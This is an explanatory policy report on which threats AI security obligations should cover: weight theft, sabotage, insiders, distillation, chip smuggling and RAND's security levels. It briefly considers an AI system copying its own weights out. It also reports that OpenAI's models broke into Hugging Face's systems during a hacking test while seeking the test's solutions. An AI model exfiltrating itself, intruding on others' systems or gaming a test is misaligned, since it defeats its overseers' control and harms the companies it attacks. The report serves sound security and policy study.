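# Which threats security obligations for AI compute and model weights should cover

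## What does the scope of a security obligation decide?

A security obligation for artificial intelligence is a rule that requires someone to protect AI models, or the facilities that run them, against hostile or unauthorised acts. It may be part of a statute, a treaty, or a company's public promise. Its scope consists of the assets, acts, actors, and stages of a model's life that it covers, and the party that must provide the protection. If the scope is narrow, a developer can comply fully with a strict rule while the event that worried legislators still happens by a route the rule doesn't cover.

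The assets at issue are mainly model weights and compute, and they are vulnerable in quite different ways.

### Weights and compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large number of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. During training, the developer feeds the model data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the first and most computationally intensive phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as a file, which may run to terabytes, and anyone who can read the whole file can copy it.

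Model weights are worth stealing because running a model costs far less than making one. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research organisation, reasoned that a rival who wants to reproduce a model needs the data, chips and algorithmic tricks that went into it, whereas a thief who holds the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the layout of the network before training. RAND estimated the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are old, but they illustrate the size of the gap.

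A developer's safeguards do not hold once the weights are stolen. The filters that screen requests and answers, the monitoring of accounts and the power to suspend a user all run on the developer's own servers, so they do not apply to a stolen copy. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues describe this for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, and they expect stolen weights to carry similar risks, possibly with none of the mitigations that accompany a deliberate release. No one can recall a stolen copy or force an update onto it.

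As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND, relying on press reports about models from Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Both statements can be true because a leak is not always a theft. Whether it is one depends on who let the file out and what authority that person had, which is a question of scope.

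Compute means the chips and the data centres that house and power them. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), developers train and run advanced models in data centres with tens of thousands of AI chips, and many rent this capacity from cloud companies because it is so expensive to build. A data centre can't be copied like a file, and someone who stole its plans would still have to buy the chips and find the electricity. Thieves can take the chips, but then the owner no longer has them. An attacker can also stop a data centre working by damaging the equipment, cutting the power or disabling the software. Heim and colleagues mention attacks on large deployments that could shut down dozens of critical services across a country. The operator of a disabled data centre finds out at once, whereas the owner of a copied model still has it and may never learn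 of the theft.

### Theft, sabotage and misuse

Computer security has standard terms for such losses. The glossary of NIST, the American standards institute, lists three properties that security should preserve: confidentiality (no unauthorised party gets the information), integrity (the information stays accurate and complete) and availability (authorised users can access it when they need it). The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for federal information security defines security as protecting the same properties against unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification and destruction.

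For an AI model, theft means taking or copying a protected asset without authority, which destroys the asset's confidentiality. Criminal law has often understood theft as depriving an owner of a thing, but copying a file deprives the owner of nothing tangible, so a prudent drafter would write "theft or copying".

Sabotage is deliberately damaging, altering or disabling a model or the facilities it depends on. It compromises integrity, availability or both. Tampering is the form of sabotage that changes weights, code or training data without authorisation. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" more narrowly, for secret interference with a system's development that is meant to influence its behaviour, such as hidden code that gives someone unauthorised control. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, covers theft and alteration of weights together and lists replication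 of the model, degraded performance and targeted attacks among the results. A tampered model may still work well for most purposes, leaving no outage to investigate.

An insider is anyone with authorised access who could use it to steal, sabotage or misuse compute or model weights. The term describes a person rather than an act, even when it appears in a list of threats beside theft and sabotage. Insiders need not be employees. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, includes any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, and gives contractors, vendors and repair staff as examples. It also counts taking intellectual property as theft even if the insider created it, which clarifies the case of a researcher who regards the model as partly his own work.

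Insider misuse occurs when an authorised person uses a model or compute for an unauthorised purpose without taking anything. The three properties cover this poorly. If an engineer uses an unreleased model to write fraudulent letters, the weights remain secret, unaltered and available, and only the limit on authorised use has failed. The U.S. Code covers insider misuse by listing "use" among its six unauthorised acts and by including violations of acceptable-use policies in its definition of an "incident". A drafter who copied the three properties into an AI law without the list of acts could accidentally leave out insider misuse.

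### The six elements of scope

Any security obligation, however short, gives an answer on each of the following points, if only by silence.

1. The asset is what the duty holder must protect. A duty that covers only weights leaves out the data centre, and it leaves out the techniques behind the model, which, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, point out, exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.
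2. The act is what the duty holder must prevent: copying, alteration, disruption, unauthorised use.
3. The actor is the party whose acts count. A drafter can name outsiders, insiders or states, or name nobody and so include everyone.
4. The stage is the point in the asset's life at which protection applies, whether training, storage, transfer or use.
5. The duty holder is the party that must provide the protection: a developer, a data-centre operator or a state.
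6. The harm is the result that the obligation exists to prevent, and it normally settles which models are important enough to include.

The stage at which a duty applies is perhaps the easiest part of its scope to overlook. Someone who corrupts training data does so before the finished weights exist, when a duty to protect "model weights" may not yet apply. The choice of duty holder also matters if a developer rents its chips, because another company then controls the fences and guards. A rule that binds only the developer reaches that company through the lease, if at all. Heim and colleagues propose placing legal obligations directly on compute providers, who would have four roles, including securing the infrastructure.

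A security obligation can be limited to models that could cause harm. RAND excluded from its study any model whose weights are not critical to secure, and observed that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once its developer has published it. Without a limit based on harm, the maker of a small, harmless model would have the same duty as the maker of the most dangerous one.

RAND's study shows how a scope decision works. The asset it covers is the weights of frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models of their time. The acts it covers are theft, copying and mimicry, and the measures it recommends are for AI organisations to carry out. It leaves out integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access to a model through its public interface, though it acknowledges that all of these matter. These omissions are reasonable for a study with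 a limited brief, but a legislature that adopted RAND's recommendations as a legal duty would adopt the omissions too, unless someone noticed them.

Covering every threat would be expensive, and the protections can work against each other. Bengio and colleagues expect that closing the gaps in weight security alone would take substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, and that some of the measures would take years. The best way to keep weights secret is to isolate them, but customers want to reach the model online at any hour. RAND notes that this demand limits how far a developer can isolate a commercial model. A spare copy in another city helps a developer recover from sabotage, but it also gives a thief a second place to try. So a drafter who adds an act to the list may also change what developers must do to comply with the rest of the list.

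### One clause and six cases

A legislator might well write, on a first attempt, "the developer shall protect model weights against theft by outsiders". This clause is clear and addresses the threat most people think of first. The table shows how it applies to six events.

| Event | Property lost | Covered? | Element that excludes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider copies the weights | Confidentiality | Yes | None |
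| An employee copies the weights | Confidentiality | No | Actor: an employee is not an outsider |
| An outsider alters the weights | Integrity | No | Act: alteration is not theft |
| Attackers physically damage a data centre | Availability | No | Asset: the clause protects weights only (the act fails as well) |
| An authorised employee uses an unreleased model for fraud | Authorised use | No | Act: nobody takes anything (the actor fails as well) |
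| An AI system copies its own weights out | Confidentiality | No | Actor: the system is not an outsider |

Under CISA's definition, the exclusion covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, because all of them count as insiders. "Outsiders" are then only people who never had legitimate access or inside knowledge.

The data-centre case and the fraud case each fall outside the clause on two elements, so changing only one element would not cover either case. Adding "and employees" would cover an employee who copies the weights but not one who commits fraud, because the clause would still cover only theft. The data-centre case may also fall outside the clause for a third reason, if the building belongs to a cloud company that the clause does not bind.

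The last row is the most open to argument. A lawyer might say that an outsider is anyone the developer has not authorised to remove the weights, including a runaway AI system. The developer would answer that the system was not an outsider, because it was running on the developer's own machines with access that staff had granted. This seems the more natural reading. Calling the system an insider would not obviously help, since CISA's definition begins with "any person". CISA revised its insider-threat guide in September 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI concerns AI that people use to manipulate or deceive. One definition of confidentiality in the NIST glossary rules out disclosure to unauthorised "individuals, entities, or processes", and a running program is a process. A duty to preserve confidentiality under that definition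 could therefore cover a system that sent its weights to an unauthorised program or server elsewhere, though the definition was not written with AI in mind.

Developers may still have some protection against the five events that the clause doesn't cover. Much the same controls that keep outsiders from reading a developer's weights will keep most of them from altering the weights, and many firms watch their employees for commercial reasons. But because the clause is narrow, no one could require these measures of a developer that neglected them. The clause also leaves the standard of protection open, even for the event in the first row. This matters because a developer that can stop an amateur may be unable to stop an intelligence service. RAND sorts attackers into five classes to help define that standard.

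### Protective duties, offences and export controls

Two other kinds of law deal with stolen or transferred technology, and people often cite them as if they already required AI developers to secure their models.

A criminal offence binds the wrongdoer, while a protective duty binds the party that holds the asset and applies before anything has happened. If an employee copies the weights and sells them, a court may convict the employee under trade secret or computer crime law, even if the developer had left the file open to the whole office. The federal rules that accompany the U.S. Code definitions impose a protective duty, requiring agencies to provide protection in proportion to the risk and magnitude of the harm that unauthorised acts would cause. An agency that ignores the rule is in breach even if no intruder ever comes. Conversely, a developer might suffer a theft without breaching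 its duty, if it met the required standard and the attacker still got past its defences.

The two kinds of rule can therefore differ in scope, even in a single instrument. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material requires states both to protect certain material and to punish those who steal it. A treaty can make an act a crime without requiring anyone to guard against it.

Export controls typically forbid a holder to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad, or to certain recipients, without a licence. In a typical breach, a company willingly sells or shares something that it owns and was free to use at home. This can happen even if the company's security is excellent. These controls give a firm some reason to restrict access to the item, since an employee who sends it abroad may put the firm in breach. But they do not in themselves require the firm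 to protect the item from theft, and they do little to address sabotage of a data centre when nothing crosses a border.

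## What can be stolen: weights, methods, model outputs or chips?

Model weights are the most obvious target for theft, but a rival can catch up without them by learning how the developer trained the model, training another model on its outputs, or obtaining more chips. A legislature could extend a duty to protect weights against theft to cover any of these. It would first need to know whether the duty holder could realistically prevent the loss and whether a court would call it theft.

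### Weights

Stealing finished weights spares a thief the cost of training, but the size of the resulting lead is less clear. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could erase years of technological advantage. Yet Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the best closed models are less than a year ahead, on prominent benchmarks, of the best open models, whose weights anyone can download. A thief gains only the stolen model's advantage over those open models. By that estimate, most thefts would put the thief ahead by months rather than years, though an unreleased model might be worth more, and benchmarks may not measure the ability the thief wants.

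Weights are easier to guard than know-how because they are a file the developer can keep in a few places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that one of RAND's 2024 benchmarks requires weights to stay on servers and off laptops, which rules out whole categories of attack. This won't stop every attacker, and *AI Security Priorities* counts protection against the most capable adversaries among the hardest problems in AI security.

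Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. Two break-ins in 2026 are relevant to whether there is still no confirmed weight theft.

In July, intruders entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*, OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had done this during a test of their hacking ability. In OpenAI's first account, the models were trying to get the test's solutions. Hugging Face did not report any loss of weights.

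The other case, at Fireworks AI, does involve weights. The company helps more than 10,000 customers build and run AI models. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. On 24 October intruders came in again through a cloud provider that hosted the company's development machines, and ran their own workload there (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). The company's notice of 9 November added that intruders had reached some customers' datasets and model weights. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes these weights as incomplete, while 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, calls them unfinished. The difference matters because a fragment of a weights file is probably useless by itself, whereas a model saved partway through training may run quite well.

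By early November 2026, no confirmed case of outsiders taking a leading developer's finished weights appears to have become public. It would be a stretch to count the Fireworks incident as the first, because the weights belonged to Fireworks' customers, nothing suggests that any of their models was among the most capable of its time, and press accounts use both "accessed" and "stole".

The incident makes that clean record less reassuring. In its first notice, Fireworks reported no sign that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, relaying a Bloomberg report, links the loss of the partly built models to the first breach. If that is right, the company did not know of the loss when it told customers about the break-in. Other companies may also have lost weights without noticing.

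The case also shows how a duty to prevent theft can bind the wrong party. The customers owned the weights, Fireworks held them, and the second intrusion came through a third company. A duty on "the developer" might bind only the customers, who had no control over the systems that failed.

### Training methods and code

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These insights may improve training, refine a model after its main training, or make a finished model cheaper or better to run. The definition excludes weights, raw data and anything already public.

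A thief who steals a method must still train a model, but can use the method to improve many models. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on. Better methods also reduce the need for chips. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved roughly every eight months.

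Someone who steals a method still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, or a buyer who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use DeepSeek as an example of what methods can achieve. The Chinese developer's models rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with, by public accounts, about a tenth of the computing power. The $5.6 million cost that DeepSeek reported covers only the final training run, not earlier research. Analysts put its total spending on hardware at well over $500 million, so its methods probably explain less of its success than they would if it had spent only $5.6 million.

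Know-how is harder to contain than a file because it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and researchers who leave take what they remember with them. A file of several terabytes takes time to move and may set off an alarm, but a person can pass on some of the most valuable ideas in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's study thought that the central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

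The study lists 44 attack methods, six of them specific to know-how, and proposes five insight security levels. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it and should withstand the attacker class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Private internal copies of AI tools; intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for leavers |
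| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments for research; a ban on personal devices; monitoring of staff behaviour |
| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | Networks with no outside connection; shielded rooms; strict rules on foreign travel |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | No remote work; no one with access to more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

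The measures at levels 1 and 2 are close to ordinary good practice. Those at level 3 begin to slow the work, and those at levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organisation operates. Compartmentalising information is a particular burden because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

These levels rest mainly on the judgement of twenty experts, not on trials against real attackers. The experts largely agreed about the lower levels and about the danger from people who are bribed, planted or indiscreet. They disagreed about the upper levels, where those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought shielding and soundproofing essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed credentials and badly configured systems, so a developer could prevent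 some losses fairly cheaply.

The word "theft" fits an outsider who copies a code repository. It doesn't fit an employee who says too much at a conference, since the employee means no harm and the listener has taken nothing. Nor does it fit a rival who works out the same technique independently, although from outside this may look identical to a leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking whether the transfer was authorised rather than whether the person had legitimate access. "Unauthorised acquisition or disclosure" would therefore suit methods better than "theft".

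A drafter would also have to say which methods to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which insights developers should keep secret, and note that experts strongly disagree about whether spreading general improvements does more good than harm. A duty to secure code and documents seems workable, but a duty to keep all know-how from leaving would push developers towards level 5 and would still fail if someone disclosed what they knew.

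### Model outputs

Distillation means training one model, usually a weaker one, on the answers of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The practice becomes contentious when a competitor does it without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. It counted over 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, over 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and over 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it said laboratories get access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In some prompts, the companies asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which makes better training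 material than the answer alone. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic's later figures are much larger. According to *Anthropic и власти США обвиняют китайские компании в дистилляции ИИ-моделей* (2026), an article in the Russian computer-security magazine Хакер, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million requests between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their users' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training.

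All these numbers come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls on chips, which it says the campaigns help to justify. Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, account data and in some cases confirmation from other companies, but its post doesn't include the underlying records. In September three American agencies, CISA, the NSA and the FBI, made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, which adds some weight, though the agencies aren't neutral either. The number of requests also doesn't measure how much ability passed from one model to the other.

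Even if the figures are right, it is unclear what kind of wrongdoing they show. Fortune (2026) presented the February accusation as a dispute over where standard industry practice begins. The argument for calling it theft is that the distiller uses deceit to get much of what makes the model valuable, in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Хакер reports that resellers used invented identities, stolen bank cards and stolen access keys. The argument against is that the weights never left Anthropic's servers, which sent out answers as they do for any customer, and that the deceit was about who was asking and why.

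Breach of terms describes this more accurately, and that is what Anthropic itself alleged in February, in a post that never used the word "theft". But terms of service bind only those who accept them. Anthropic says that another Chinese company, SenseTime, bought saved conversations with Claude from outside suppliers, and such a buyer may never have agreed to the terms. Defenders of distillation can go further and call it ordinary competition, since companies in most industries study rival products and AI developers trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. This is a fair reply to the complaint about copying, but it doesn't excuse the use of false identities or stolen cards.

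For a protective duty, whether distillation counts as theft matters less than what the developer can do about it, and a developer that sells answers can't stop customers from keeping them. A single prompt from a distiller may look harmless, so Anthropic recognises a campaign by its pattern, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of coordinated accounts. When it bans one account, another takes its place. In February it reported new detection tools, stricter identity checks on some types of account and the sharing of warning signs with other companies. If the later counts are comparable with the earlier ones, these measures didn't stop distillation from growing. A law could reasonably require developers to watch for bulk extraction and verify suspicious customers, but nearly every developer with a public product would breach a duty to prevent distillation altogether. RAND's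 2024 study listed mimicry separately from theft, and a drafter could do the same.

### Chips and computing time

Of these assets, only chips are physical goods. Locks, guards and stock records deal with most of the risk of chip theft, but larger losses may happen without a break-in.

One of these is unauthorised use. According to 杨, the Fireworks break-ins were an example of LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to AI services and resell it while the victim pays for the computing. 林 cites research by Google and its security firm Mandiant that puts the cost as high as $100,000 in a day, and at $1 million in total for some organisations. "Taking or copying" covers this poorly, because the owner still has every chip but loses the use of them for a time. English law has a similar problem with electricity, which doesn't count as property that a person can steal, so there is a separate offence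 of abstracting it. A drafter could likewise add "unauthorised use" to the list of acts. Duty holders can do a good deal about it, since attackers usually get in with a stolen key or password. Fireworks responded by replacing credentials and removing unnecessary privileges.

Smuggling and diversion differ from theft because the manufacturer has been paid for the chips. Smuggling typically involves a dealer who buys chips and ships them to a country or customer that export rules exclude. Diversion is a broader term for chips that end up with a user, or in a use, other than the one declared to the seller. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before. Requiring data-centre operators to guard their buildings would do nothing about chips that never arrive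 there. To prevent diversion, a law would have to make manufacturers and dealers check their customers and keep track of resale.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes that states guard advanced AI chips much as they guard enriched uranium. Both are physical, scarce and very hard to make, so a government that controls the supply can keep dangerous projects from starting. States would license exports, track chips after sale and inspect them. Manufacturers would build in features that check a chip's location and could disable it if it left the permitted area.

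The comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium works well for production, since few companies can make either, but less well after the sale. Ordinary businesses own large numbers of chips, and a customer abroad can rent their computing power without owning any, whereas a bomb-maker must have the uranium. Even a small loss of uranium is alarming, because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. Training a leading model, by contrast, takes tens of thousands of chips, so a thief couldn't do it with a dozen.

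Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, but the number of chips needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If computing needs went on halving every eight months, the same performance would take about one sixty-fourth of the computing power after four years. A rule that tracked only large clusters would gradually cover fewer of the systems that pose a given level of danger. Unlike uranium, chips also produce a file of weights, which can be stolen while every chip stays in place. On the other hand, a chip can carry electronics that report its location. The nuclear model therefore supports keeping records of large stocks and resales, but gives less reason to treat the loss of a few chips as an emergency.

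### Published weights

Nobody can steal weights once their developer has published them, because everyone has permission to copy them. A licence may still restrict what people do with the model, as Meta's Llama licences do, but ignoring those restrictions is a breach of the licence rather than theft. Before publication, the duty to prevent theft applies in full, although someone who steals the weights a week before release gets them only a week earlier than everyone else.

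A duty to prevent theft therefore protects the developer's choice about who may have the model. That makes sense if a legislature wants to protect property or preserve a commercial lead. If it wants to keep dangerous abilities away from malicious people, it also needs a separate rule about release. Otherwise, a company might have to guard a model's weights against foreign intelligence services yet be free to post them online.

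For most models, the case for letting developers publish the weights is strong. Bengio and colleagues explain that open weights let people who could never afford to train a leading model adapt one to uses such as a minority language or medical note-taking. Users can also run the model on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data private, and many more researchers can look for flaws. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the signatories acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Many of the signatories have commercial reasons for this position, but Hugging Face's experience that month supports it. When the company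 investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on advanced closed models wrongly flagged its work as an attack and blocked it, so it used open-weight models instead.

Developers cannot recall published model weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering harmful material out of the training data can resist later misuse ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also weaken useful abilities. They also describe judging a release by its "marginal risk", meaning the danger it adds to that from models and other technologies already available. Many releases look harmless by this measure, but small increases can add up to a large one.

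Distillation also matters more to a duty to prevent theft when the distilled model is openly released. Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accused, publishes the weights of its Kimi K3 model. It is not publicly established how much, if at all, Kimi K3 benefited from Claude's answers. But a company that distills a closed model and publishes the result can give the public some of what the closed developer was protecting, even if that developer's weights are never stolen.

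Some developers may release a model's weights in stages, to progressively larger groups before the public. Until the weights are public, each recipient holds a secret copy that someone could steal, so a security duty would have to bind each recipient as well as the developer until then.

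## How capable an attacker must the duty holder withstand?

A law requiring a developer to prevent the theft of its weights could demand very different security measures depending on whether the expected attacker is a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Most proposals now describe this difference using the scale from RAND's 2024 study of weight security.

### RAND's classes of attacker

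RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access they draw on. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection a system needs to withstand the class with the same number. For each level it also set a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures that its experts thought would provide that protection.

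| Class and level | Typical attackers | Rough resources for one operation | Examples of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; basic staff training |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them; two independent layers of security |
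| 4 | Leading state-backed groups, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, and RAND offers the types of attacker only as examples, so a single government can appear in several rows. RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A clause that excused developers from resisting "states" would be broader than its drafter probably intended, because it would excuse them from resisting even a crude phishing email from a government office. Naming a level of capability instead would avoid this.

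To work out what each security level needs, RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, blackmail and armed break-in. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported non-public cases. For each class of attacker, the experts then scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation was to carry out each vector successfully. Broadly, RAND assigned the defence against a vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1.

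Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for all attackers up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5. A company could reasonably ignore those eight if it worries only about criminals and its own staff, but not if it expects a state to attack.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

The scores are expert judgement, and RAND was open about how rough they are. Of the 32 people it interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies and four had previously worked at such organisations. The rest were government security staff, security specialists from industry and two experts on insiders. Most commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. RAND showed them its tentative scores, held workshops and settled on what it called a "center of mass" of opinion rather than a mathematical average. It overruled an expert only when known cases contradicted the expert's claim.

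The experts largely agreed on the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, which cover the weaker attackers, and differed about details of SL3. They disagreed about the basic idea of SL4 and SL5, which cover the stronger ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on a few dozen at most. A legislature that relied on the scale would therefore have firm expert support for a duty aimed at criminals, but much weaker support for the details of a duty aimed at states.

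The scores are also a limited guide to the danger a particular company faces. The experts imagined an average technology firm with security at about SL1, so the scores show which attacks need defences rather than how often those attacks would defeat a well-defended developer. Each score also covers only one operation. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance of success, ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 per cent of the time. RAND thought its assessment might understate the threat, because successful spies often stay hidden for years and few of their operations become public.

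RAND described its benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. It defines a system at SL5, the highest level, as one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations. A statute requiring developers to "prevent theft by OC5 attackers" would therefore require more than SL5 offers. A duty to take specified measures and test them against a specified attacker would be easier to obey and enforce.

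### A standard for SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, sets out 262 security controls adapted from Special Publication 800-53, the NIST catalogue that American federal agencies use. The controls address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND aimed for controls that a company could introduce step by step within six to twelve months, though the actual time would presumably depend heavily on the company's existing security.

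The standard is designed to stop organised cybercrime and insiders. It therefore leaves out two levels of the 2024 scale, OC4 (the ordinary work of the leading state-backed groups) and OC5 (their rare top-priority operations). Many of its controls would still slow a state down, but a company could implement all 262 and remain vulnerable to the best-funded and most patient attackers.

Lisa Thiergart (2025), in the talk *Security*, guessed that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few had begun on parts of SL4, and that some were well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, put them at roughly SL3. Both estimates are informal, and neither rests on a published audit. According to the commentary, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access. This does not necessarily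 mean the group copied the model's weights, but it is some cause for concern because SL3 should make this kind of entry difficult.

### Work on SL4 and SL5

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March 2026, is the most detailed attempt since then to specify SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, produced it and works with security staff from AI companies, data-centre firms and government. The draft uses RAND's OC5 attacker, which has 1,000 people and a budget of up to $1 billion.

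Under the draft, a developer would keep its most dangerous models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, the systems that handle the weights would sit in separate "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run. A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave would stop anyone from removing the weights even if every other defence failed. The rooms would follow American government rules for handling intelligence secrets, with shielding against stray radio signals, interlocking doors and at least two authorised people present at all times.

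Some of the necessary protections don't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the security features of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor, and that chip makers' commercial security plans exclude physical attacks. They don't know whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attack by a state. If the links can't, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on physical media, which might rule out training a model across several sites. They are also unsure whether any private company can vet its staff well enough.

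The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft concentrates on work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives a target of three to six months, but predicts that, on the present path, SL5 will arrive only after AI systems have begun to automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect the models to be most worth stealing at that stage.

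Cost estimates are scarcer than timetables. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 data centres would require tens of billions of dollars. He proposes starting with a feasibility study and small pilot sites. No comparable public figure seems to exist for SL4, even though a legislature would probably consider that level next. SL4 is less well documented than SL3 or SL5, but RAND warned that its measures demand much greater sacrifices of convenience and efficiency than SL3's do.

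### What the companies have promised

AI developers have already had to decide which attackers to name in their safety policies. These policies are voluntary, but they show which attackers companies include and exclude when left to decide for themselves.

Anthropic has changed which attackers its security must withstand several times. Its policy sets stricter safeguards for more dangerous models through AI Safety Levels, and ASL-3 was the first level to require serious protection against theft. In September 2023, the company promised that ASL-3 security would harden its systems against non-state attackers and provide some defence against states. By March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The ASL-3 standard at that time required protection against criminal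 groups, terrorists, corporate spies and employees, but not against state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic reasoned that an ASL-3 model should add little to what such a state could already do.

In May 2025 Anthropic reportedly narrowed its ASL-3 security standard again, so that it no longer covered employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. About a week later the company first applied the standard to a model. The change made the standard easier to meet by excluding some of the people best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so ASL-3 and SL3 no longer covered the same attackers.

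The February 2026 rewrite went further. The original policy rested on what Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model crossed a capability threshold. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had also committed to pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards in time. Anthropic now argues that some of these commitments make sense only if its competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps that division.

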